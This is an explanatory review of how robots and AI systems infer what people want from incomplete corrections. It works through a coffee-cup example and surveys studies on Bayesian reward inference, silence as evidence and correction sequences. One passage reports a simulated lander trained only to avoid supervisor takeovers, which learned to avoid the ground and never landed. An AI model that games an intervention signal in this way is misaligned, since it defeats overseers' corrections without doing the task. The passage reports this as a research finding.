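# Learning from Human Feedback That Is Not Yet Complete

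## What a partial correction leaves open

Learning from human feedback is the part of robotics and machine learning in which a machine estimates what a person wants from what the person does, says or chooses. It exists because people find it hard to write down in advance everything they want. One common kind of feedback is a correction, which is any change a person makes or asks for because a machine's behaviour or output is not what they want. People often fix one fault and mean to deal with the others later, so a machine that learns from each correction as it comes may be learning before the person has finished correcting it.

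A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee from a cabinet to a table. It holds the cup too high, so the cup would break if it slipped, and at an angle, so the coffee may spill. A person sitting at the table pushes the arm down to a good height but does not correct the tilt. The robot has a few seconds of movement left.

The robot measures the same force whether or not the person has finished correcting it. If they have finished, the push covers everything they want changed. They could see the cup's tilt and had a hand on the arm, but they left the angle as it was, so it must be acceptable (perhaps the cup is nearly empty). If they haven't finished, the push is one step in a series and the tilt may still be wrong.

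If the robot treats a correction as finished too early, the coffee spills or the person has to step in again. A robot that learns what the person wants, and not just where to move, can also carry the mistake into other situations. If the robot instead doubts a correction that was complete, it slows down, asks about something the person had already settled, or straightens a cup that was fine and has to be corrected again. Which error is worse depends mostly on how full the cup is, because a fuller cup spills more easily.

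Some learning methods implicitly assume that the feedback they receive is complete. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) examines robots that learn from the moments when a supervisor takes over, focusing on methods that count the absence of further takeovers as success. This works only if the takeovers are informative enough to identify the behaviour the person wants. RLIF, a method that only tries to avoid takeovers, performed well when they were highly informative and got worse as they became less so.

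### From disturbance to information

The attempt to recover what a person wants from their behaviour goes back to inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores each possible behaviour, and looks for behaviour that scores well. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from the behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave algorithms for doing this and identified a difficulty that also applies to partial corrections. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and one that gives every behaviour the same score fits any behaviour.

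Engineers who built robots to work beside people traditionally treated a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the most common scheme, the arm yields to a hand like a spring and returns to its planned path when the hand lets go. The person in the example would have to hold the cup down all the way to the table. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) argued that people usually push a robot because it is doing something wrong, so the push is evidence about the objective, meaning what the person wants.

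Ten people tested the idea on a real robot arm. The arm tilted a cup in one task, carried it too high in another, and passed it over a laptop in a third. Each participant corrected an arm that learned from pushes and one that only yielded to them. With the learning arm, people used less force, spent less time pushing, and got motion closer to the target. They rated how well each arm had understood them on a seven-point scale, and the learning arm averaged 5.10 while the other averaged 1.70. They found neither arm easier to predict.

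Each of those tasks, however, had only one fault. Tilt and height never went wrong together, and the experimenters showed participants the desired motion beforehand. The study is good evidence that robots should learn from pushes, but it could not test what it means when a person leaves a fault uncorrected. Bajcsy and colleagues acknowledged that when a task has more aspects, a push may be informative about only some of them. According to *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), later work has mostly continued to use the robot's displacement as evidence. That paper adds the case where the person moves something in the scene instead.

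### Features, weights and belief

Most of the robot studies share a small amount of mathematics. A trajectory is the full path of states the robot passes through while doing the task. A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour, such as height above the table or the angle of the cup, added up over the trajectory. Each feature has a weight, which expresses how much the person cares about it. The reward for a trajectory is the weighted sum of its features, a form that Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used for learning from an expert's demonstrations. For the cup:

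reward = (height weight × height) + (tilt weight × tilt)

Both weights are negative if the person dislikes height and tilt. Suppose the original trajectory has a height of 4 and a tilt of 3, and the push lowers the height to 1 but leaves the tilt unchanged. With a height weight of −2 and a tilt weight of −1, the original trajectory scores −11 and the pushed one −5, a gain of 6. If the person cared ten times as much about tilt, the scores would be −38 and −32, and the gain would still be 6. Tilt contributes the same amount to both scores and cancels, so comparing the two trajectories gives no information about the tilt weight.

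To make that comparison, the robot first has to turn a brief force into a whole trajectory. In Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), *Physical Interaction as Communication*, the robot smoothly bends its planned trajectory in the direction of the force and treats the result as the trajectory the person intended.

The robot does not know the weights. What it can have is a belief, a probability for every candidate set of weights, which it revises by Bayes' rule:

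new belief in an objective ∝ old belief × probability of the person's action under that objective

(The sign ∝ means "proportional to"; dividing by the total makes the new probabilities add up to one.) Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explained why it is useful to keep a belief over many reward functions instead of choosing one. In a small example, three different reward functions, each with its high value in a different place, all explained the same observed behaviour.

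A full belief takes a lot of computation to update while an arm is moving, so Losey and colleagues have the robot track only the single most probable set of weights. The push did not change the cup's tilt, so their basic update leaves the tilt weight at its starting value, and the robot keeps tilting the cup. It acts as if the person had finished correcting it, without having gathered any evidence of that. A single estimate also doesn't show whether many corrections support it or none do. For this reason, Losey and O'Malley (2018) argued in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections* that a robot should also "know what it does not know". They used a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an estimate together with its uncertainty.

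### The noisily rational person

Bayes' rule needs one more ingredient: the probability that a person with a given objective would act as this person did. Nearly everyone in the field takes it from the same formula:

P(choice given objective) ∝ exp(β × value of the choice)

In the noisily rational model, people are more likely to choose better options, but they don't always choose the best one. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this model can describe demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and even switching a robot off, once the modeller has specified the options the person was choosing among and the robot behaviour each option stands for.

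The number β (beta) sets how consistently the person picks the better option. At β = 0, they choose at random. If one of two options is better by 1 unit, they choose it 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. In the limit as β goes to infinity, they always choose the best option, so the true reward function must score the chosen option at least as high as every alternative.

In the laptop task, suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the person wants the cup kept away from the laptop and that they do not mind it passing over. For someone who minds, steering round the laptop is worth 2 units more than passing over it. At β = 1, such a person would steer round it 88% of the time, and an indifferent person 50%. After one push round the laptop, the robot's belief that the person minds rises from 50% to 64%. A second push raises it to 76% if the robot treats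 it as separate evidence.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026), which uses the formula's other common name, describes it as the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning and derives it from a set of axioms. One axiom is that adding an irrelevant option should not change how often a person picks one existing option relative to another. The formula is just as common in work on language models, where people compare pairs of outputs in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that developers usually fix one β for all the comparisons, and proposes varying it with how reliable each comparison is likely to be.

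Real corrections are noisy. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people who knew how to operate robots by remote control supervised a simulated robot on three tasks. Their corrective actions were often suboptimal, and every participant fell further short of the best possible path when intervening than when demonstrating. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested mismatched values of β on simulated experts in small grid worlds and found that slightly underestimating the expert's rationality was safer than overestimating it.

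That advice only partly helps with the cup. With a high β and a model in which the person could have fixed both faults, the robot treats every detail of the push as deliberate, including the unchanged angle, so it favours the reading that the correction is finished. A low β weakens that inference, but it also weakens what the robot learns about height. It also attributes the unchanged tilt to noise, which is the wrong explanation if the person plans to fix it next.

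More depends on which options the model includes. If the only alternative to the push is the original trajectory, the push gives no evidence about tilt, as calculated above. If the options also include a trajectory that is both low and upright, the person's failure to choose it becomes evidence that they do not care about tilt. Jeon and colleagues model a correction as a choice among all the adjustments the person could have made, which would include the upright one. They also warn that the robot never observes this set of options and can get it wrong. Perhaps straightening the cup in the same movement was too awkward to be a real option. Losey and colleagues account for some of this by including a penalty for the person's effort. But their starting model also assumes that the person chooses each push as though the robot will know the true objective from the next moment on, and a person who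 believed that would have no reason to plan a second push.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, start from a weaker and probably safer claim. Working with 876 corrections from 120 people, they assume only that the corrected motion is better than the motion it replaced. The corrected motion may be just an acceptable recovery from a bad moment. In the cup example, the robot would learn about height without concluding anything about tilt, though it must still decide how to hold the cup.

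### Why the rest is missing

A person may leave the tilt alone because they can fix only one thing at a time. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries between them. The person can attend to only one arm at a time, and when they guide it away from an obstacle, they push it towards the other arm and squeeze the bag. A robot that learned from this push alone would conclude that the person likes the bag squeezed. The person will correct the second arm next, so the robot mainly has to avoid drawing a firm conclusion before they do.

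Or the person may know what they want for the tilt but not have mentioned it yet, and would say so if asked. In that case, a question takes little effort and works well, as does a proposal they can confirm or reject.

The third possibility is that the person does not yet know what else they want. Someone who has never watched this arm carry a cup may have no view on the cup's angle until they see it held two different ways. Showing them options will therefore help more than asking what angle they would like.

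Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found similar divisions in *How Systems Treat Intent*, a review of 198 papers on interactive AI systems, mostly for creative work such as writing, coding and design. They separate details for which any reasonable choice will do, details for which the user has an answer but has not conveyed it, and details for which the user has not yet formed an answer. The first case is the same as the finished reading, and systems that assume it fill in a default and let the user edit. Systems that assume the second ask targeted questions, offer a short list or request an example. Systems that assume the third generate candidates or explore with open-ended questions. Ram and colleagues point out that follow-up questions can look identical on the screen but serve different purposes in different cases, so a designer who copies a question without the assumption behind it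 can easily end up with the wrong tool.

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) simulated undecided users. These users begin with a vague wish, such as a poem with an animal in it, and can state a more specific one (a pet, then a cat) only after the assistant has mentioned it or shown it. The researchers instructed two small language models to help these users discover what they wanted. Qwen offered concrete options, and its score for wishes uncovered rose from 35.2% to 39.0% in creative writing. Llama mostly asked clarifying questions, which the simulated users could not answer, and its score fell from 45.6% to 40.0% in a drawing task.

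Part of that result comes from how Kim and colleagues designed the simulated users, who cannot answer open questions about wishes they have not yet formed. Their study with 75 real people is better evidence. Participants who did writing tasks with a model trained on these simulations were more satisfied and finished sooner than those who used the comparison models. The simulated users also never give up a wish once they have discovered it. Real people do, and a person who sees the cup upright and low may decide that the original height was fine.

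## Estimating whether the person has finished

The push shows that the person wants the cup lower, whether they fix everything at once (the finished reading) or one fault at a time (the unfinished reading). How likely they are to care about the tilt too depends on which reading is correct.

### The cup in numbers

A small calculation shows how far apart these two readings are. Its numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration, not measurements. The person cares either about height only or about height and tilt, and the robot starts out thinking these equally likely. A person who cares only about height corrects the height alone with probability 0.9, and the remaining 0.1 allows for slips. For a person who cares about both, the probability of correcting height alone depends on how they work:

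- It is 0.05 if they fix everything at once. The noisily rational formula gives about the same figure at β = 1 with the weights used earlier (−2 for height and −1 for tilt), because straightening the cup as well would have gained them another 3 units.
- It is 0.45 if they fix one fault at a time and are equally likely to start with either.

Bayes' rule then gives the chance that tilt matters too. The equal starting beliefs cancel out:

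finished reading: 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 5%

unfinished reading: 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.9) ≈ 33%

After the same push, the robot's estimated probability of a tilt problem is more than six times as high if it treats the correction as unfinished rather than finished. That estimate, 33%, is still below the initial 50%, because a person who cared about both faults might have corrected the tilt first. The estimate depends heavily on the order in which people actually make corrections. If they always corrected height first and the robot's model included this, the 0.45 would become 0.9, and the push would give no evidence about tilt.

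A robot that does not know how this person works can treat the two readings as equally likely. The probability that someone who cares about both height and tilt would correct only height is then the average of 0.05 and 0.45, which is 0.25, and the chance that tilt matters is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.9), or about 22%. This is slightly above the midpoint of 5% and 33% because the push is also evidence about how the person works. People who fix one fault at a time make more height-only pushes, so the robot's belief that it is dealing with one of them rises from 50% to 59%. Whether a 22% chance justifies waiting or asking depends on how bad a mistake would be.

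### What silence adds

The robot can also learn from what happens next. Suppose that a person who still means to fix the tilt does so with probability 0.3 in each interval of, say, half a second. The chance that they do nothing for five intervals is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. A person who thinks they have finished does nothing for certain. Multiplying each possibility's weight by its chance of silence gives:

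| The person | Weight after the push | Chance of five silent intervals | Weight after the silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about height only | 0.900 | 1 | 0.900 |
| Cares about both, fixes everything at once | 0.025 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Cares about both, fixes one fault at a time | 0.225 | 0.168 | 0.038 |

The chance that tilt matters is the sum of the last two weights divided by the total, which is about 6.5%. It cannot fall below 2.7% however long the robot waits, because a person who meant to fix everything at once and missed the tilt will not correct it later.

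Suppose the phone rings just after the push and the person leaves the room. They would be silent whatever they wanted, so every entry in the silence column becomes 1 and the estimate stays at 22%. If the robot cannot tell whether they have left and assigns each possibility a 50% probability, five silent intervals lower the estimate only to about 15%. A sensor that detects whether the person is still there may help more than a longer wait.

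A person who is still there may also keep quiet because stepping in is too much trouble. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, built a model of when a supervisor takes over from a robot. The supervisor has to decide before seeing the robot's next action, so they compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do:

P(taking over) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of robot's action − c)

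Here c is the effort of taking over, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which maps 0 to 50% and 2 to 98%. If straightening the cup is worth 2 units and takes no effort, the person does it 98% of the time, so their silence is good evidence that they don't mind the tilt. At c = 3 they do it only 16% of the time, so their silence is hardly any evidence that they don't mind. A person will also leave the cup alone if they wrongly think the arm is about to level it.

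In four simulated tasks, a learner that used this model matched or beat five other methods after 15 training episodes. But the simulated supervisors took over according to the same model, so these tests show that the method works when its assumptions about people are right.

Silence can be weak evidence even from an attentive supervisor. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* gives the example of a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor steps in only when it descends too fast near the ground. Under RLIF, which trains the learner only to avoid takeovers, the lander learned to stay away from the ground, so it drew no interventions but never landed. The paper proposes RIFT, which also keeps the learner close to its earlier behaviour, so that the earlier behaviour guides it where the interventions don't. This works well if the earlier behaviour was roughly right, but in the cup example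 the earlier behaviour is what tilted the cup.

Real supervisors may be no more thorough. The eight people in *Q-OIL* tended to take over when the robot had stopped making progress, so they might not intervene if a tilted cup were moving steadily towards the table. When they did step in, their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. A robot should therefore be cautious about the corrections it receives, and even more cautious about drawing conclusions when it receives none.

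When people train a machine with praise and criticism, their silence may mean disapproval. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, classified 227 sessions in which people trained a virtual agent. In 125 of them, the trainers usually rewarded correct actions and said nothing about wrong ones. In 93 they usually responded to both, in 6 they mostly just punished wrong actions, and in 3 they rarely responded at all. If a trainer in the largest group stays silent after 10% of correct actions and 90% of wrong ones, silence lowers the probability that an action was correct from 50% to 10%. The best inference from silence depends on the trainer, and Loftin and colleagues wrote an algorithm that works out the trainer's strategy during training.

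*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) reports evidence to the contrary. In its experiment, 26 people watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. They pressed neither key about 30% of the time, and a learner did better if it counted this silence as approval. This held even when the experimenters had told people that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. But the play in the videos was better than random, so approving of every action also beat disapproving of every action. Cederborg and colleagues accept that this partly explains their result.

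Neither experiment closely resembles the cup example. A person with a hand on a robot arm can correct it but cannot easily praise it, so silence is the only approval they can give. Treating silence as approval is therefore more reasonable here than in most of the sessions Loftin and colleagues studied, as long as the person is watching and could easily step in.

### The same inference in conversation

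People often draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. If a guest says only that the soup needs salt, the cook will usually assume that the rest of the meal is fine. Linguists use the term "implicature" for a meaning that a speaker suggests without stating. In the standard example, someone who hears "I ate some of the cookies" understands that the speaker did not eat all of them, although the sentence would still be true if the speaker had.

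The Rational Speech Act framework explains this with Bayes' rule. It starts with a listener who takes words literally, so "some" can mean any number of cookies from one to the whole plate. It then adds a speaker who tends to choose the words that would tell this listener most. A second listener reasons that if the speaker had eaten every cookie, "all" would have been more informative, so the speaker probably didn't eat them all. The same reasoning leads from "fix the height" to "the tilt is fine", because a speaker who minded both faults could have mentioned both.

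The inference weakens when the speaker does not know everything. According to *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021), a listener who knows that the speaker has seen only part of the situation has less reason to infer "not all" from "some", because the speaker may not have known enough to say "all". Similarly, if a person sees the cup from an angle that hides its tilt, their silence about the tilt shows only that they haven't noticed it.

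The assumption that a speaker has mentioned everything relevant also lapses when the speaker has not finished. Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, tested this with 85 preschool children and a toy that could squeak, light up, play notes and show a reversed reflection. An adult told some of the children that she would show them how the toy worked, and made it squeak. With others she did the same but immediately broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. The children then played with the toy alone. Of the three other functions, they found an average of 0.72 after the full demonstration, 1.3 after the interrupted one and 1.15 after no demonstration.

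Bonawitz and colleagues explain the result with the same reasoning as in the cup example. A helpful teacher who knows the toy would show everything it does, so a child who sees only the squeak can conclude there is nothing else to find. If something interrupts the teacher, the child cannot tell what she would have shown next. The averages fit this explanation well, but the statistical test compared the full demonstration with all the other conditions combined, so it did not isolate the effect of the interruption. In *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, teaching narrowed what children tried only when the adult had first demonstrated the function. This supports the idea that children were reasoning from what the teacher chose to show, not just responding to being taught.

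A language model needs to make the same inference and drop it if the speaker's next remark undercuts it. Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) collected 271 implicatures in *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, each followed by a remark that weakens or cancels it. In one, a speaker says they live close to a golf course, which suggests that they play there. The speaker then says that the house is taking up their time, which makes this less likely. People rated the implied meanings as likely before the second remark and unlikely after it.

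The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5.4 Thinking, matched people at recognising "some but not all" implicatures and implicatures taken from newspaper articles. Models struggled to beat chance on implicatures from real conversations, and they were also worst at revising a belief after a cancellation when the exchange was realistic. In a control test, models often picked the implied meaning without seeing the utterance or its context, so they were partly relying on what is usually true. A model that does this might correctly straighten the cup because people generally carry coffee upright, without having understood that this person was still giving instructions.

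### Estimating the person and the objective together

The calculation that gave 22% estimated both what the person wants and how they make corrections. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) worked out a similar joint estimate for language in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*. In their setting, a guide advises someone on which mushrooms to pick. A mushroom's colour and texture determine its value. Each patch contains three of the nine possible kinds, so there are 84 possible patches. The guide sees only the first patch and can give either an instruction, such as "take the spotted red one", or a description, such as "blue ones are worth −2".

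What the guide should say depends on their horizon, H, the number of patches they have in mind:

value of an utterance = reward in this patch + (H − 1) × average reward in future patches

At H = 1 only the current patch counts, and an instruction often does the job. As H grows, descriptions become better because they help in patches the guide will never see. A listener who knows H can therefore work backwards from the utterance to the guide's values. A listener who doesn't can average over the possibilities:

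belief in the values ∝ old belief × sum over H of [probability of H × probability of the utterance given the values and H]

The cup calculation has the same form, with "fixes everything at once" and "fixes one fault at a time" in place of the different horizons.

In simulations, when the guide was thinking only about the current patch but the listener assumed they were thinking further ahead, the listener generalised too far from the advice and did worse than one who took it literally. Estimating how far ahead the guide was thinking, along with the values, led to more cautious conclusions and avoided this problem. Sumers and colleagues used only simulated guides and named the lack of behavioural data as an important limitation.

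Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, then ran the experiment with people. Ninety-nine participants advised tourists who were visiting one, two or four patches, and produced 2,772 utterances. They mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting a single patch and descriptions to the rest. The researchers scored different listeners by the average reward each would earn in future patches after hearing the advice:

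| Listener | Average future reward |
|---|---|
| Takes the advice literally | 0.79 |
| Assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 |
| Assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 |
| Knows the true horizon | 0.93 |
| Estimates the horizon | 0.94 |

Estimating the horizon worked slightly better than using the known one, probably because people did not follow the model exactly even when the experimenters had set the horizon. The improvement over the literal listener came from instructions, where reasoning about the guide added an average of 0.42. For descriptions, it subtracted 0.07. People's descriptions were nearly always true, but the model allowed for exaggeration and so gave them too little weight.

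This is good evidence that a learner can estimate something about the speaker and the speaker's values at the same time. It is less direct evidence about partial corrections, because each participant gave a tourist one piece of advice and could not add to it, so no one's advice was ever unfinished. The type of utterance was also strong evidence of the horizon. A push on a robot arm is much weaker evidence of how the person works, and in the cup example it moved the robot's belief only from 50% to 59%.

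### What the person could have done

Assuming the person has finished is sound only if they could have lowered and straightened the cup in one go. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person had. In its example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger bag will conclude that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

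Freedman and colleagues measured the harm by simulating people who demonstrated routes through small grid worlds containing lava. Each person chose the best route from a limited set, and the robot interpreted the choice using a different set. The harm was the reward the robot lost compared with a robot given the person's real options. The robot lost 0.228 on average when its set included all the person's options plus a better one the person didn't have. When its set included a better option but also left out some of the person's real ones, it lost 2.059 on average and 24.7 in the worst case.

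The cup example shows how the loss can get so large. Suppose the robot correctly assumes that the person could lower the cup, wrongly assumes that they could also have lowered and straightened it at the same time, and leaves out the option of doing nothing. It then compares a low, tilted cup with a low, upright one. Both are low, so it learns nothing about height, and because the person chose the tilted one, it concludes that they prefer the cup tilted. If the person wanted to correct both height and tilt, and lowering the cup was the best push they could make, the robot has learned the opposite of their preference about tilt.

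Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers who are unsure which options a person had should assume too many rather than too few. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend assuming too few. In their example, a person steering a robot arm with a joystick cannot help spilling at least 75% of the coffee. A robot that assumes the person could have spilled none will infer that they wanted to spill it. Jonnavittula and Losey proved that if a person always picks the best available option, a robot that assumes too many options can become certain of the wrong objective. A robot that assumes too few will, at worst, learn nothing.

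For partial corrections, the advice to assume too few options seems better. In the grid worlds, assuming a larger set helped when the set still contained the best option and the person really had that option, but the average gain was only 0.04. A person who can fix only one fault at a time does not have the best option, which is to fix both, and in that case assuming a larger set led to an average loss of 0.228. These averages come from randomly chosen sets of routes, so they are only a rough guide to how real people's options vary.

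Jonnavittula and Losey also tested their approach with ten people, in tasks that included carrying coffee with an arm that tilted the cup whenever it moved across the table. Their robot compared each demonstration only with similar or simpler ones. It estimated the true objective more accurately than a robot that assumed people could demonstrate anything, and participants preferred it. But every task prevented people from showing what they wanted, so the study could not measure how much worse the cautious robot would perform with people who were able to fix everything.

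The person's options also include other ways of giving feedback. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person who switches a robot off has also chosen not to correct it or speak to it, and that the robot could learn from this choice. Similarly, if a person pushes the cup down and could have said "and keep it upright" but didn't, their silence is a little more evidence that the tilt is fine. A robot with a microphone can conclude more from a silent push than a robot without one, if the person knows it is listening.

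## Choosing what to learn from: each correction, the sequence or the final result

Pushing the cup down helps even if the tilt stays wrong, but some corrections have to make things worse first. In the grocery bag task that Li and colleagues studied, the two arms holding the bag are heading for the wrong side of a table. The first push towards the correct side has to squeeze or stretch the bag, however much the person cares about the groceries. Pushing the other arm the same way then restores the bag's shape.

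A robot could learn from each push separately, from the whole sequence of pushes, or only from the final result. Li and colleagues compared these three methods. All three use Bayes' rule and differ only in the likelihood, which is the probability of the person's corrections under each candidate objective.

### Three likelihoods

Each push bends the planned trajectory into a new one. In the formulas below, K is the number of pushes so far, and R(i) is the reward of the trajectory after push i under the objective the robot is testing.

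The independent method treats the pushes as unrelated events and multiplies their probabilities together. For each push:

P(push i given objective) ∝ exp(R(i) − γ × change made by push i)

The change is the squared distance between the robot's trajectory and the corrected one, and γ (gamma) sets how strongly the person avoids effort.

The final method waits until the person has made all their corrections and uses only the overall change:

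P(final trajectory given objective) ∝ exp(R(K) − γ × change from start to finish)

The sequence method gives the corrections a joint score, D, which Li and colleagues call accumulated evidence:

D = [sum over pushes of α^(K − i) × R(i)] − γ × [sum of the squared forces]

P(all pushes given objective) ∝ exp(D)

The discount α (alpha) makes earlier trajectories count for less. With three pushes and α = 0.5, the trajectory after the last push counts in full, the one before it counts for half and the first counts for a quarter. Li and colleagues include these intermediate trajectories because they expect people won't crush the bag just to finish sooner. The effort term lowers the probability of objectives under which some of the pushes would have been unnecessary.

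The sign ∝ hides the hardest step. To get a probability, the robot has to divide exp(D) by its total over every series of K corrections the person could have made, and this total differs between objectives. Li and colleagues approximate it by its largest term:

P(all pushes given objective) ≈ exp(D − D*)

Here D* is the best score that anyone with that objective could have reached in K corrections. The likelihood is 1 if the person did as well as possible, and it shrinks as they fall short. Finding D* means deciding when to push and how hard, so the researchers' algorithm tries random sets of times and optimises the forces for each. D* doesn't depend on what the person does, so the robot can compute it for each candidate objective in advance and look it up during the task.

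This normaliser accounts for most of the difference between the methods. If α is 1, D is almost the same as the sum of the exponents in the independent formula. But the independent method compares each push with the other pushes available at that moment, so a person who squeezes the bag seems not to mind squeezing it. The sequence method compares the whole series with the best possible series. In the grocery task, even the best series squeezes the bag halfway through, so the squeeze doesn't suggest that the person doesn't mind it.

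### Simulated robots and real arms

In the first of two experiments, 15 people used the arrow keys in a web browser to correct simulated robots that were heading for the wrong goal. The robots also had to avoid a danger zone, take a short route and, when there were two, keep a constant distance apart. With one robot, the final method was about as accurate as the sequence method, because people could fix almost everything and the end result contained nearly all the information. With two robots, people could still correct only one at a time. The final method became much less accurate, and the sequence method did best.

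In the second experiment, nine people pushed two real arms carrying a grocery bag, for five episodes each. The robot had to pick the right objective out of three:

| Method | Accuracy | Episodes correct, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 82% | 37 |
| Final | 53% | 24 |
| Independent | 31% | 14 |

The independent method did no better than guessing, which would have been right a third of the time. More feedback did not help, and the robot's belief in the right objective sometimes started high and then fell as more corrections arrived. The final method did better, but the limit of one arm at a time left some stretches of the finished trajectory in the right place and others with the bag in the right shape, but not both throughout.

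Accuracy varied widely between the nine participants. The experimenters had told them the objective, shown them the desired motion, and asked them to correct the robot as well as they could with as little effort as possible. The sequence model assumes people behave much like this, so its advantage may be smaller with people who haven't had these instructions. Choosing among three objectives is also far easier than estimating a weight for every feature. The independent method's poor result is harder to attribute to the study's conditions, because the method misinterpreted corrections even from careful, well-informed teachers.

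### Two pushes in numbers

An invented example shows how the misreading happens. Suppose two pushes bring the bag to the right place, and that squeezing it by one unit is either twice as important as a unit of progress or not important at all:

| | Progress | Squeeze | Reward if squeezing matters | Reward if only progress matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one push | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
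| After two pushes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The person does mind squeezing. The robot initially assigns equal probability to the two objectives and uses the noisily rational formula with β = 5.

Suppose the robot first compares each push with leaving things as they are. The first push slightly lowers the reward for someone who minds squeezing, so they would make it only 38% of the time, while someone who cares only about progress would make it 92% of the time. This lowers the robot's belief that squeezing matters from 50% to 29%. Both would probably make the second push (over 99% and 92% of the time), so it raises the belief only to 31%. Even after the person has restored the bag's shape, the robot still considers it unlikely that they care about the shape.

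Now suppose the robot assumes that the person chose a whole plan (no push, one push or two) by its end result. Two pushes are clearly the best plan under both objectives. A first push begins both the one-push and the two-push plans, so people with either objective would make it more than 99% of the time, and the robot's belief stays at 50%. It rises to 52% after the second push. The robot avoids the mistake but learns hardly anything about squeezing, because both objectives usually lead to the same two pushes.

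If the robot knew that the person had finished after one push, the squeezed bag would be strong evidence that they don't mind squeezing, because someone who minded would almost never leave it like that. The robot's belief that squeezing matters would drop to 5%, compared with 50% if more pushes were coming.

Judging plans by their end results works only if any damage along the way can be undone. If the first push breaks the eggs, restoring the bag's shape doesn't mend them, so a person who cares about the eggs would look for another way. This is a good reason to include the intermediate trajectories in D, as Li and colleagues do.

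### Corrections the person has not made yet

The sequence method compares the corrections made so far with the best possible series of the same length. It does not represent corrections the person still plans to make. After one push (K = 1), the independent, final and sequence formulas differ only in how they measure effort.

In the bag example, suppose that a push too slight to move the bag counts as a correction, and ignore effort. For someone who minds squeezing, the best score in one correction is 0 and the actual push scores −0.1, so its likelihood is exp(−0.5), or 0.61. For someone who cares only about progress, the likelihood is 1. The robot's belief that squeezing matters therefore falls from 50% to 38%. After the second push, the person has done as well as anyone could under either objective, so the belief returns to 50%. The independent method, with the same approximation, would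 stay at 38%. The sequence method corrects the error once the series is complete, but until then the robot acts on a false belief. If it replans after every push, it may squeeze the bag further before the person can reach the other arm.

The cup example has only one push so far, so the sequence method by itself changes nothing. The result depends on which single corrections the robot assumes were possible. With the weights used earlier (−2 for height and −1 for tilt), lowering the cup gains 6 units and straightening it gains 3. If one correction can fix only one fault, lowering the cup is the best choice whether the person cares only about height or about tilt as well. The push then gives no evidence about whether tilt matters, but it does count against a tilt weight of −10, because straightening the cup would then have gained 30 units. The robot learns only that the tilt is not much more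 urgent than the height, which seems about right. If the person could have fixed both faults in one movement, the push falls 3 units short of the best correction for someone who cares about both. Its likelihood drops to exp(−3), or about 0.05, and the robot returns to the finished reading.

To account for future corrections, a robot would have to add up the probabilities of all the plans that begin with the push it has received. The example above had only three plans, but a real task has far more, and the robot would also need a model of the order in which people tend to make the corrections in each plan.

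### Only better than before

The weaker assumption that Wang and Fitzgerald make, that a correction is merely better than what it replaced, is also the basis of coactive learning, which Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, introduced for systems such as search engines. The system proposes something, the person returns a slightly better version, and the system adjusts its weights:

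new weights = old weights + features of the person's version − features of the system's version

When the person pushes the cup down from a height of 4 to 1, the height weight changes by −3 and the tilt weight again stays the same.

The person never has to provide the best version. The theory requires only that each correction achieves some fraction f of the improvement that was still possible:

gain from the correction ≥ f × largest possible gain − slack

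The slack covers corrections that achieve less than this or make matters worse. Shivaswamy and Joachims proved a limit on the average regret, which is how far the system's proposals fall short of the best ones on average. After T rounds:

average regret ≤ C ÷ (f × √T) + average slack ÷ f

C depends on the size of the features and of the person's true weights. Without slack, the limit shrinks towards zero for any f above zero, so a system can learn even from someone who only ever fixes part of what is wrong. But learning may be slow. If each correction achieves a tenth of the possible improvement instead of all of it, the same guarantee takes 100 times as many rounds.

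Coactive learning also requires the person to keep correcting for as long as something is wrong, though the corrections can come in stages. Suppose the robot gets the height right next time, and the person doesn't correct the tilt. The gain is zero although an improvement was possible, so the missing correction counts as slack. If that happens every time, the average slack never shrinks, and neither does the second term of the limit.

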